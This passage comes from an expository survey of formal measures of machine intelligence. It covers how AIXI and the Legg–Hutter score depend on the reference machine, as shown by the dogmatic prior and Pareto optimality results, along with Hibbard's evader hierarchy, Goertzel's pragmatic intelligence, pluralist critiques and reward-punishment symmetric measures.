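Their second construction has no such weakness. The dogmatic prior ties AIXI to a policy chosen in advance, provided that the policy promises at least a small amount of reward. Let $\pi$ be any deterministic policy that a program can compute, $\xi$ an ordinary universal mixture and $\varepsilon$ a small number such as 0.01. Now define a second mixture, $\rho$, that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. After the first departure from $\pi$, the reward is 0 for ever, an outcome that Leike and Hutter call hell. The dogmatic mixture combines the two. Leike gives it a slightly simpler form in his thesis than in the 2015 paper:

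$$\xi' = (1-\varepsilon)\,\rho+\varepsilon\,\xi$$

Every environment still has a positive weight, so $\xi'$ is still a universal mixture. For $\varepsilon=1/128$, a machine that produces it reads seven extra bits at the start of each program. If all seven are 0, it runs the rest normally. For any of the other 127 combinations, it runs the rest together with a routine that compares the agent's actions with $\pi$ and sets every reward after the first difference to 0.

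Suppose AIXI has followed $\pi$ up to a history $h$ and is considering its next action. If it continues with $\pi$, it expects the same reward from both parts of the mixture, namely $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$. If it departs, it expects nothing from $\rho$ and at most 1 from $\xi$, so the total is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 0+\varepsilon\cdot 1=\varepsilon$$

AIXI therefore follows the policy $\pi$ as long as $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ is above $\varepsilon$. It deviates only if the policy's expected future reward is close to zero.

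Experience doesn't weaken a prior like this as long as the agent follows $\pi$. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the latest observation, and under $\pi$, $\rho$ and $\xi$ give each observation the same probability. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the odds in favour of hell therefore stay at 99 to 1, however many observations the agent makes. A single departure from $\pi$ followed by any positive reward would refute $\rho$, but the agent doesn't depart because it calculates that departing is the worse choice.

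Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which each correctly predicted bit earns a reward of 1. If the policy $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, AIXI with the dogmatic prior for $\pi$ expects an average reward of about 1/3 for following $\pi$ and probably zero reward forever for deviating. It therefore keeps getting two bits in three wrong, although guessing by coin toss would earn an average of 1/2. AIXI can get stuck in the same way on one lever of a row of slot machines, or in any loop that yields some reward.

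An agent that cares only about the next reward is the one exception in prediction tasks, where it does succeed. Once it can foresee that the guess $\pi$ prescribes is wrong, it expects almost no reward from obeying, so the threat of hell no longer deters it from disobeying.

### Scores near the bottom and the top

A small enough $\varepsilon$ makes AIXI follow $\pi$ for any chosen number of steps, and discounting makes later steps hardly count. Leike and Hutter conclude that for every computable policy, some version of AIXI comes arbitrarily close to that policy's value in every environment. They use this to show that AIXI's score can be almost as low as possible.

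The lowest score belongs to an agent that minimises expected reward. Minimising is as hard as maximising, since replacing each reward $r$ with $1-r$ turns one task into the other. The score can't reach 0, because one simple environment always gives the full reward, or 1, because another never gives any. A finite lookup table can come as close to the minimiser's score as one likes, just as one can for AIXI's. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that table copies it, so AIXI's score, measured with the original reference machine, is close to the minimum.

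One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the machine used for scoring. Let $a$ be AIXI's first action. Suppose a new mixture puts weight $1-\varepsilon$ on an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after $a$ and 1 forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most $\varepsilon$, while every policy with a different first action scores at least $1-\varepsilon$.

Conversely, every computable policy $\pi$, even doing nothing, scores within any chosen margin of the maximum on some machine. This follows from the dogmatic prior, under which following $\pi$ is nearly the best that any agent can do. That argument doesn't show that the maximum itself is high, but a simpler construction brings the score of $\pi$ close to 1. It puts most of the weight on an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step until the agent first departs from $\pi$, and 0 afterwards.

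The machine can also distort the distances between scores. Lookup tables can approximate every score that any policy achieves, but the scores needn't fill the whole range. Leike and Hutter put a weight of 0.999 on an environment where the first action leads either to full reward forever or to none forever. Every deterministic policy therefore scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, and an agent's score depends almost entirely on how it chooses its first action. Leike adds in his thesis that agents that act at random can fill the gap. For example, an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its first action scores about 0.5.

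### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had offered another argument for AIXI that seemed to avoid the weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has it, and their proof is short:

1. Suppose that some policy $\tilde\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi$ everywhere and better somewhere.
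2. The two policies must then differ after some finite history $h$ that both could produce.
3. Build an environment that replays the responses in $h$, whatever the agent does, and then looks at the next action. If it is the action of $\pi$, the reward is 1 for ever, and otherwise it is 0 for ever.
4. In this environment $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the first step.

A program can compute this environment even if $\pi$ is uncomputable, because it only has to store one finite history and one action. Leike later extended the proof to policies that act at random. So Pareto optimality gives AIXI no advantage over an agent that does nothing.

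Hutter defined a stronger version of Pareto optimality, called balanced Pareto optimality, which compares policies by the weighted sum of their differences in value over all environments. AIXI satisfies it, but most policies don't. However, a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the highest Legg–Hutter score, so this property also depends on the reference machine.

Combined with Hibbard's machine, this proof shows that the choice of machine can reverse the ranking of any two deterministic agents that ever act differently after a history both could produce. For any such pair, some environment favours the first agent and another favours the second. Hibbard's construction can give either environment half of the total weight and make the rest negligible, so the agent favoured by that environment ranks higher. In *Realism about the external world* (2026), which concerns induction,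 the predictions of a theory built on universal machines are those that hold whichever machine one chooses. The same approach would fail for intelligence, because no comparison between such agents holds on every machine.

### The search for a natural machine

The machines in these proofs are contrived, so an obvious reply is to rule them out. One could require that any acceptable machine $U'$ has a short interpreter on some standard machine $U$, and that $U$ has a short interpreter on $U'$. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the lengths for their two constructions, and Leike's thesis added a third, the Gödel prior:

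| Construction | Extra bits to run the bad machine on $U$ | Extra bits to run $U$ on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | $K(U)+K(m)+O(1)$ | $m$ |
| Dogmatic prior | $K(U)+K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)+O(1)$ | $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ |
| Gödel prior | $K(U)+K(\text{PA})+O(1)$ | $0$ |

Here $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program for $U$ on $U$ itself, and $O(1)$ is a constant. The requirement works against the indifference prior, because an agent that lives for a million steps needs an interpreter of a million bits. It does little against the dogmatic prior. The interpreter in one direction is at most 7 bits long for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 20 bits for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. The interpreter in the other direction is also short if $\pi$ is simple, and doing nothing is about as simple as a policy can be. Any limit strict enough to exclude the machine with the dogmatic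 prior would probably exclude many ordinary machines too.

The Gödel prior is aimed at AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI that runs only programs whose estimates of their own expected reward it can prove correct. The modified machine also searches for a contradiction in PA, the standard axioms of arithmetic, and would output an impossibly high reward if it found one. If PA is consistent, the search never succeeds, so the machine gives the same outputs as $U$ and every agent keeps its score. But AIXItl would have to prove that the search never succeeds before it could verify any program, and Gödel showed that PA can't prove its own consistency. AIXItl therefore verifies no programs and never acts. A machine with a zero in the last column of the table can still stop an approximation of AIXI from acting.

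Calling an interpreter short also presupposes a standard machine, so the problem of choosing one remains. Markus Müller tried to avoid this in 2010 by ranking machines according to how easily other machines simulate them. As Leike and Hutter describe his method, each universal machine simulates another with a probability that depends on the length of the interpreter. If one moved from machine to machine with these probabilities, the share of time spent at each might settle into a fixed distribution, with the largest shares going to machines that others can simulate with short interpreters. Müller found that no such distribution exists.

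Averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice either. A weighted average of universal mixtures gives every environment a positive weight, so if the averaging weights are computable, the result is also a universal mixture. Leike and Hutter use the simplest case in their constructions, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) connects it to a theorem in that paper. The paper concludes that if some class of machines is especially suited to induction, the weights on its members can't be arbitrary, which narrows the search for natural machines but doesn't identify any.

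Hibbard's own, more practical remedy is to write the environments in an ordinary programming language, with fixed memory and no recursion, and to admit only programs between a minimum and a maximum length. The minimum stops a few very short programs from dominating, and the maximum keeps the number of environments finite. Actions and observations would be numbers, as in most descriptions of the physical world. The shorter version he published in 2009 repeats the proposal for an ordinary numerical language but leaves out the limits on length.

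Hibbard also explains why a measure can't treat all environments alike. If all environments with $n$ internal states that never return to an earlier state get equal weight, every agent scores exactly the average of the possible rewards. For each environment that gives one reward for a certain action in a certain state, another gives a different reward there and is otherwise identical. The agent can't tell them apart before it reaches that state, and it never gets there twice, so nothing it has learned helps. A useful measure therefore needs a bias toward environments whose past helps predict their future. Hibbard wants this bias to come from the physical world. His proposal would exclude the contrived machines, but two reasonable languages could still produce different rankings in close cases like the learner and the rigid agent.

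*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone adopt one minimal machine by convention, as a "Schelling point", an option that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. Each person could still write programs in a preferred language by supplying an interpreter for it as background information. The paper's bounds on prediction show the influence of that information explicitly, which makes them clearer. This helps less with scoring agents because, as the paper notes, one can build any finite piece of background information into a new universal machine. People who supply different information are therefore in effect using different machines.

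Another response is to prove only what holds on every machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that using a universal prior replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine and encoding. Its main theorem about similarities between an agent and its surroundings holds for all such choices. Theorems like this can describe a universal prior, but they can't rank agents, as the reversals above show.

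Legg and Hutter now treat the choice of reference machine as more than a technicality. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report they co-wrote, says that researchers often consider the choice irrelevant in the limit but that it may matter in practice. It suggests collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on that data. This would probably produce a more useful prior than an arbitrary machine, but it replaces the choice of machine with a choice of data, since someone has to decide which sources are interesting.

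Leike and Hutter accept that the score depends on the reference machine. Following a 2014 paper by Peter Sunehag and Hutter, they call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence, meaning that an agent is intelligent only with respect to a given machine. On this view, a score is meaningful once the machine is specified, just as a speed is meaningful once the frame of reference is specified. But physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, while the only general way to convert scores between machines is the loose inequality with the factor $2^c$.

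### Standards that don't depend on the machine

Leike's thesis also looks for standards of good behaviour that don't use a prior. The main candidate is asymptotic optimality, which requires that in every environment of the class, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best that any agent could get from that point on. This definition doesn't weight the environments, so it doesn't depend on the reference machine.

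AIXI doesn't meet this standard on any machine. Laurent Orseau's proof uses an environment in which the agent can collect a reward of 1/2 at every step or explore a long path that gives no reward. At some point AIXI stops exploring because the reward it already gets is good enough. Another environment is identical up to that point but later offers a way to get the full reward. AIXI never discovers it there, so from then on its value stays 1/2 below the best possible.

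Agents that explore more can do better. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp normally acts like AIXI, but when it expects to learn enough, it spends a whole planning horizon gathering information. The horizon is the number of future steps that carry nearly all the remaining discount weight. If the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning its average shortfall over time goes to zero. But if the horizon grows in proportion to age, as it does with discount weights of $1/t^2$, each exploration lasts a fixed fraction of the agent's age, and no deterministic policy can meet even this weaker standard.

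Thompson sampling is a simpler method. The agent picks one environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for one horizon, and then picks again. Leike proved that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment of the class, with no condition on the horizon.

These guarantees apply only in the limit. An agent may waste its first billion steps and still be asymptotically optimal, so the standard can't be used to compare two agents over any finite period. Agents either pass or fail, and get no score.

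It can also conflict with the score. Leike describes a set of $n$ possible slot machines, each with $n+1$ levers. The first lever always pays $1-\varepsilon$, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With $n=100$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 100 steps to play, an agent that maximises expected reward keeps pulling the first lever and earns a total of 1 less than perfect play. Thompson sampling searches for the best lever and earns about 50 less.

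Traps make the conflict worse. An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any of them might lead to a better reward. Once it is caught, all its actions are equally bad, so any action is optimal and the agent still counts as asymptotically optimal. Leike credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the formulation that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal.

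Leike proves a more useful guarantee for environments in which an agent can recover from its mistakes. If the discount function is also well behaved, an agent whose expected shortfall goes to zero loses a shrinking fraction of the total reward it could have earned. This guarantee cannot extend to all computable environments. In one of them, the first action decides between full reward forever and nothing forever, and in another the two actions are swapped. Whichever action an agent takes first, it earns nothing in one of the two.

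## Which environments count, and how long an agent has to learn

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, the Legg–Hutter score would still depend almost entirely on a finite set of fairly simple environments and count reward from the agent's first step. Hibbard objected to both features in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) and proposed a measure without weights.

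His first complaint is that people don't judge each other by their performance on simple tasks. Environments with longer programs are usually harder, and we tend to give more credit for harder problems. Hibbard had already suggested in 2008 that the mismatch arises because the Legg–Hutter score uses programs as questions, with longer programs posing harder ones, whereas a predictor searches for programs as answers that explain its data, and shorter answers are better. He also saw a reason to give shorter programs more weight, since coin tosses produce them more often and one might want to weight environments by how often they occur.

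As long as there are infinitely many environments, no other set of weights would remove the problem. Using finitely many environments avoids it, and the weights can then even rise with complexity. But with a finite set, all agents that master every environment get the same score. Hibbard makes this criticism of the anytime test, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's modified version of the measure.

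His second complaint is that the score counts an agent's first attempts at a task, whereas we let people learn a task before we judge how well they do it. For example, an agent might face a lock with 1,024 possible codes. It can try one code per step, and it earns a reward of 1 at every step from the one on which it enters the right code. An agent that tries the codes in order is certain to open the lock, but with a discount factor of 0.9, its average value over all possible codes is only about 0.01, and each extra bit in the code halves that figure.

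Hibbard argued in 2008 that if all environments share the same time weights, even the best agents will earn almost no reward as complexity increases, so complex environments should allow more time. This is true of environments where the agent must guess a hidden password, but not of every complex environment. If the screen shows a thousand-bit password, an agent can copy it without practice. Hibbard also accepted that fast learning is part of intelligence, so a measure shouldn't ignore speed altogether.

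Legg and Hutter's own version of the measure has no discount rate, which weakens the complaint a little. For every environment in their sum, there is another that gives the agent feedback on its performance for a million steps before it starts giving rewards. But the practice period makes the program longer. If this adds 20 bits, the environment with practice has about a millionth of the weight of the one without it.

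### Hibbard's hierarchy of opponents

In Hibbard's alternative, the agent (the predictor) plays a guessing game against the environment (the evader). In each round both choose a bit, knowing only the other's earlier bits. The predictor wins the round if the bits match; otherwise the evader wins. The agent passes against an evader if it wins every round from some point on. It can lose any number of rounds before then, so it has as long as it needs to learn.

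In the simpler of Hibbard's two versions, players are finite state machines, devices with a fixed number of internal states and a table that gives the next state and the next bit. Level $m$ contains every evader with at most $m$ states. An agent's intelligence is the highest $m$ at which it passes against every evader, or 0 if it fails at level 1. To separate agents at the same level, Hibbard adds the round $t$ after which the agent makes no more mistakes against any of these evaders. The full score is the pair $(m,t)$, where a higher $m$ and a lower $t$ are better.

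Level 1 has only four evaders. A predictor can pass it by keeping a list of all four, predicting the bit that the first evader left on the list would play, and then crossing off every evader that would have played a different bit from the actual one. In round 1, both players' previous bits count as 0.

| Evader with one state | Predictor's last mistake |
|---|---|
| Always plays 0 | none |
| Always plays 1 | round 1 |
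| Repeats the predictor's previous bit | none |
| Plays the opposite of the predictor's previous bit | round 3 |

This predictor scores $(1,3)$. It fails at level 2 because an evader that alternates between 0 and 1 soon empties the predictor's list. The predictor then always plays 0 and loses every other round.

The same method of elimination works at every level. An incorrect evader either makes a wrong prediction and is removed from the list, or agrees with the real opponent forever and causes no errors. The list is finite, so the predictor is itself a finite state machine. Reversing its output gives an evader that defeats every predictor with at most $m$ states, so each level can be reached by some agent, but no finite agent passes them all. The list grows quickly with $m$, since there are $(2m)^{2m}$ possible tables with $m$ states, which is 256 for level 2, 46,656 for level 3 and about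 $10^{26}$ for level 10.

The other version of the game uses ordinary programs and limits their computing time. It starts from a list $g_1, g_2, \ldots$ of the primitive recursive functions, which are those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions it fixes in advance. The time limit for level $m$ in round $k$ is

$$f_m(k)=\max\{\,g_i(j) : i\le m,\ j\le k\,\}$$

and the level contains every evader that, from some round on, takes fewer than $f_m(k)$ steps to compute its $k$-th bit. So that weak agents can get different scores, Hibbard suggests putting slow-growing functions first: $g_i(k)=i$ for the first hundred, then $g_i(k)=(i-100)\,k$ for the next hundred. An evader at level 50 then has fewer than 50 steps per bit, while one at level 150 has fewer than 100 or $50k$, whichever is larger. Every agent whose own computing time is primitive recursive has a finite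 level, and some such agent reaches each level.

This measure and the Legg–Hutter score rate lookup tables very differently. A finite table of AIXI's actions can come close to AIXI's Legg–Hutter score. In the guessing game, however, a table that plays the same bit forever once its entries run out has an intelligence of 0, because it loses to an evader that always plays the other bit. The version with finite state machines needs no reference machine, since counting states doesn't depend on one.

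The drawback is that the test is narrow and its pass condition is strict. An agent that beats every evader with up to a hundred states except for a single one-state evader still scores 0. Hibbard suggests relaxing the pass condition to winning a fixed share of rounds greater than one half, but the agent would still have to meet it against every evader. The game also can't test caution. One of the two bits will win the next round whatever the agent has done before, so no mistake prevents it from winning later.

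### Weighting environments by relevance

Hibbard drops the weights, whereas Goertzel (2010) replaces them in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*. He wanted a measure that suited humans and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised for particular environments and goals. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe argue that any real intelligence with limited resources will combine generality and specialisation in this way, because its structure reflects the tasks for which it developed.

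Goertzel separates the goal from the environment. A goal $g$ is a function that turns the history so far into a reward, and the agent receives the goal as an additional input. The pragmatic general intelligence of an agent $\pi$, as restated in Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), is

$$\Pi(\pi)=\sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T} p(\mu)\;q(g,\mu)\;\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\;V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

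Here $p(\mu)$ is the weight of environment $\mu$, $q(g,\mu)$ is the weight of goal $g$ in that environment, $T$ is a time interval, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$ is the agent's expected total reward over that interval. The factor $\tau$ is 1 if the length of the interval suits the goal and 0 if it doesn't. A goal such as learning a language might count over a thousand steps but not over ten, which gives the agent some of the learning time that Hibbard wanted. The formula applies only where the sum is finite, and the sum may be infinite for an agent that never stops, because it passes through infinitely many intervals of any given length.

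The weights can be anything, including the universal ones. Take the three environments from the earlier worked example, with one goal and one interval for each. If an engineer expects the simplest environment 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent, the rigid agent that always takes action 1 scores 0.95 and the learner scores 0.9. If the engineer expects them 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the time, the rigid agent's score falls to 0.55, while the learner's stays at 0.9. The formula gives the right answer in both cases if the engineer knows what the agent will face, but it offers no guidance to someone who doesn't know.

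A second formula, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides the reward by $Q$, the amount of computing resources the agent used to get it. This strongly favours agents that use little computation. If the learner uses ten units of computation and the random agent uses one, the learner scores 0.09 and the random agent scores 0.5. An agent that collects a few unearned rewards can score arbitrarily high if its $Q$ is close enough to zero. As an alternative, Goertzel mentions treating time, memory and energy as separate objectives to balance against the agent's goals.

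He measures breadth separately. Each combination of environment, goal and interval contributes a share of the agent's total success, and breadth is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread. With eight equally weighted combinations and equal use of resources, a chess program that succeeds in only one has a breadth of 0 bits, and an agent that succeeds equally in all eight has a breadth of 3 bits. An agent that does equally badly in all eight also has 3 bits, so breadth distinguishes general agents from narrow ones but does not measure how able they are.

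### Environments that contain other agents

A lemma in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* shows that no single deterministic environment, however well chosen, can measure intelligence and so make weights unnecessary. A deterministic agent and a deterministic environment can interact in only one way, so another agent could earn exactly the same reward by repeating the first agent's actions and ignoring its own observations.

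A good measure therefore needs many environments, but most randomly generated ones make poor tests. According to *AI Evaluation* (2014), in most of them all agents get the same score, or they "die" or get stuck after a few steps. Researchers have partly dealt with this by using ergodic environments, in which an agent can always recover from its earlier actions, or environments without fatal mistakes.

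How much this matters depends on how the score is used. An environment that rewards every agent equally adds the same amount to every score, so it can't change the ranking. If such environments had 99 per cent of the weight, the gap between the best agent and the worst would be at most 0.01, and someone who tested agents on a random sample of environments would waste 99 trials in 100. Environments that kill agents early are a bigger problem for the definition itself, because the result depends on a few actions the agent took before it could have learned anything.

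Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues looked for better environments in social life. Adding other agents isn't enough, since an opponent with the intelligence of a stone makes an environment social in name only. They wanted the agent to interact with others of similar intelligence. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) describes their solution, the Darwin–Wallace distribution, named after the two discoverers of natural selection. It builds up the environments in generations:

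1. In generation 0, one universal machine supplies the environments, with simpler ones more likely. Each environment has places for any number of agents.
2. A second universal machine supplies the agents for these places, again with simpler ones more likely.
3. Two mechanisms then update the environments and the agents from one generation to the next.

A simple form of selection shows how this could help. Suppose that 1 per cent of the agents in generation 0 can learn and the rest act at random. Learners earn an average reward of 0.9 and random agents 0.5, and each type's share of the next generation is proportional to its current share multiplied by its average reward. If those averages stayed the same, learners would make up about half of the population after eight generations and 92 per cent after twelve, so an agent tested against the twelfth generation would nearly always face a capable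 opponent.

As Genewein and colleagues point out, Legg and Hutter's set of environments already includes every computable world with living beings in it and every computable cooperative task. The Darwin–Wallace distribution changes how much these worlds count. Someone still has to choose two reference machines for generation 0 and decide at which generation to stop.

### Are simple environments more likely?

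*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) gives the usual reason for the weights, that they encourage agents to apply Ockham's razor. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) call such appeals to Ockham's razor misguided. They approve of judging intelligence by performance across a wide range of environments, but see no good reason to favour the simple ones.

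Part of their case doesn't apply to the formula. They object that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently, but Kolmogorov complexity is exact once the reference machine is fixed. Different machines do assign different complexities, as the previous section showed. They also ask why a scientist should pick one hypothesis when several fit the data, but the universal mixture keeps every hypothesis that fits.

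Their main objection, which is harder to answer, is that they know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. The physical world ranges from elementary particles and single cells to societies and galaxies. They also cite Tom Sterkenburg's recent defence of Ockham's razor in machine learning, which deliberately avoids assuming that the truth is simple. If the weights are meant to be the probabilities that an agent will meet each environment, they need supporting evidence, which Legg and Hutter don't offer.

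Legg and Hutter could appeal to their other argument, that intelligence tests reward the simplest continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8. But we presumably think 10 is a clever answer because such guesses tend to work in our world. If so, the argument supports the kinds of simplicity that people have found useful, which may differ from simplicity as measured by program length on an arbitrary machine.

Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers other ways to combine results from many environments. The first step is to discard dominated options, meaning those that aren't Pareto optimal. Of the options that remain, a Bayesian chooses the one with the best weighted average, which is the form of the Legg–Hutter score. The maximin rule chooses the option with the best worst case. The minimax-regret rule measures how far each option falls short of the best possible result in each environment,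 and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Dominitz and Manski say that decision theory doesn't rank these three rules, though Manski has long favoured minimax regret.

None of the alternatives can rank agents across all computable environments. Discarding dominated policies removes nothing, because every policy is Pareto optimal. Maximin gives every agent a score of 0, because one environment never gives any reward. Minimax regret also ties all agents. For each string of $n$ bits, there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 if the agent's first $n$ actions match the string and 0 otherwise. Any policy, random or not, produces at least one of the $2^n$ strings with probability at most $2^{-n}$, so its regret in that string's environment is at least $1-2^{-n}$. Since $n$ can be arbitrarily large, every agent's regret comes arbitrarily close to 1.

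A measure over the whole class therefore needs weights or something else that favours some environments. The alternative rules become useful only for a smaller class, which is what Dominitz and Manski want. They suggest that intelligence might be the ability to work out a realistic set of possibilities, without dismissing any that can't be ruled out or ignoring credible information. They admit that this moves the vagueness to the words "realistic" and "credible".

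### A single scale for all agents

Any weighted sum also assumes that success in one environment can make up for failure in another. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) treats the Legg–Hutter formula as a clear case of "intelligence realism", the view that intelligence is one universal capacity on which we can rank all systems. Pluralists think there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a way of life, and that no common standard exists.

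One of their examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking how far and in which directions it has travelled. In a forest, where obstacles block the way, navigating by landmarks works far better. Suppose an ant has a value of 0.9 in the desert and 0.1 in the forest, and a bird that relies on landmarks has values of 0.3 and 0.8. The ant ranks higher if the desert has more than about 54 per cent of the weight, and otherwise the bird does. A pluralist would say that the two pairs of values contain all the facts, and that the ranking adds information only about the weights.

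Realists reply that the ant and the bird solve the same abstract problem, planning a route under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists answer that the "same problem" exists only in an outside observer's description. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the pluralist position. If every strategy that suits its niche counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

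The formula assumes less than the realism they describe. AIXI is best only on average, and other agents beat it in particular environments, so they are wrong that it presupposes a single policy that is best in all contexts. The score depends only on behaviour, so it does not require intelligent systems to share an algorithm. It does assume that its weights fairly trade off performance in one environment against performance in another. One could avoid this assumption by reporting a separate value for each environment and ranking one agent above another only if it does at least as well in all of them. Over the full class, this is Pareto dominance again, which ranks no agent above another.

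### Learning efficiency and limited resources

In 2019, François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Oldenburg and colleagues contrast this with measuring performance on particular tasks, and describe his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles, as a test of general fluid intelligence. Chollet's measure differs most clearly from the Legg–Hutter score for an agent whose designer has built in the solutions to thousands of simple environments. This agent gets a high Legg–Hutter score because it earns reward from the first step, and the formula doesn't account for where its knowledge came from. It would score very low on efficiency, which has to take into account what a system already knew and how much practice it had. Including practice in the measure also deals with Hibbard's complaint about time. But prior knowledge and experience are difficult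 to quantify for agents as different as a person and a program. The result is still a single number, so the pluralist objection applies to it as well.

Pei Wang requires an intelligent agent to work with limited resources, a condition Legg and Hutter left out of their measure. By this requirement, AIXI isn't the most intelligent agent, because it never has to decide what to leave out of its calculations. Hibbard found Wang's argument convincing in 2008, and cited an estimate that the universe can hold at most $10^{90}$ bits and has performed at most $10^{120}$ elementary operations. In 2011 he was more reserved, and saw some use in measuring what an agent can do regardless of the resources it needs. Wang's requirement is a condition for intelligence and doesn't by itself determine which of two agents has more of it. Wang later proposed criteria for judging definitions of intelligence, adapted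 from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, lists them as similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. The Legg–Hutter formula does well on exactness, but Wang's requirement is arguably closer to ordinary usage, since everyone we normally call intelligent has limited time and memory.

### The case for keeping every environment

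Genewein and colleagues consider the objection that an average over all computable worlds isn't what matters in ours. They accept that one could restrict the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest", but say that this would add strong assumptions, at least implicitly, and invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. They expect that a more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a fixed set of benchmarks, but that AIXI must eventually do better as the set grows broader, provided it has had the same training data.

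An agent loses its guarantees under a strict limit because every environment outside the class has a weight of zero. Bayes' rule updates a weight by multiplying it, so that weight stays at zero. If the real world is one of the excluded environments, no amount of evidence will lead the agent to believe in it.

But these guarantees concern the hypotheses that an agent considers, which needn't match the environments that an examiner uses to score it. An examiner can test agents only on human tasks while an agent still keeps every computable environment among its hypotheses. AIXI might then no longer score highest, but that would be a small loss, since it ranked first by construction. The point about assumptions is stronger, because anyone who restricts the class of environments has to say which tasks will matter, including tasks that no one has thought of yet. Legg and Hutter's measure also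 makes such assumptions through its reference machine.

Genewein and colleagues also mention lowering the weight of irrelevant environments without excluding them. For any computable set of relevance weights $p$, such as Goertzel's, a new mixture can give $p$ a share of 127/128 and the ordinary universal mixture the remaining 1/128. Every environment keeps at least 1/128 of its old weight, so the result is still a universal mixture. A predictor using it would make at most seven more mistakes on any deterministic sequence than the original bound allows, because $128=2^7$, but no such limit holds for an agent. The same construction produced the dogmatic prior, with the threat of hell in place of relevant environments, so choosing which environments matter and choosing a reference machine are largely the same decision.

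## Rewards, punishments and other goals

Relevance weights and reference machines affect how much each environment counts, but success in an environment is still the total reward, which is never negative in Legg and Hutter's version. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) allows rewards from −1 to 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward. Its measure sums over environments in which every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1. The expected total has to be required to exist because, with negative rewards allowed, some totals don't, for example when rewards of 1 and −1 alternate forever.

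### Dual agents and symmetric machines

The dual of an agent $\pi$, written $\bar\pi$, acts after each history as $\pi$ would if every past reward had the opposite sign. It therefore seeks punishments as skillfully as $\pi$ seeks rewards. The dual of an environment $\mu$, written $\bar\mu$, reverses the signs of both the rewards in the history it reads and the rewards it gives out.

In a game with two levers, the left lever gives a reward of $2^{-k}$ at step $k$ and the right lever gives $-2^{-k}$. The dual game reverses the signs. A learner starts on the left, stays with a lever after a positive reward and switches after a negative one. Its dual also starts on the left, but stays after a negative reward and switches after a positive one.

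| Agent | Total in the game | Total in the dual game | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dual of the learner | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Always pulls left | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A dual agent interacting with a dual environment produces the same actions and observations as the original pair, with the same probabilities, but every reward has the opposite sign. So the value of $\bar\pi$ in $\bar\mu$ is minus the value of $\pi$ in $\mu$, and the value of $\bar\pi$ in $\mu$ is minus the value of $\pi$ in $\bar\mu$.

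A reference machine is symmetric if $K(\mu)=K(\bar\mu)$ for every computable environment. On such a machine,

$$\Upsilon(\bar\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}V^{\bar\pi}_{\mu}=-\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}V^{\pi}_{\bar\mu}=-\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\bar\mu)}V^{\pi}_{\bar\mu}=-\Upsilon(\pi)$$

The last step holds because the duals of all the environments are the same environments in a different order.

Alexander and Hutter make any machine symmetric by requiring each program to begin with the keyword POS or NEG, which takes one bit. After POS, the new machine runs the rest of the program as the old one would. After NEG, it reverses the signs of the rewards in the history, runs the rest of the program on the result, and reverses the signs of the rewards that come out. Changing the keyword thus turns a program for $\mu$ into an equally long program for $\bar\mu$. The construction also needs a suitable code for histories,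 because the machine receives the program and history as one string and has to find where the history starts.

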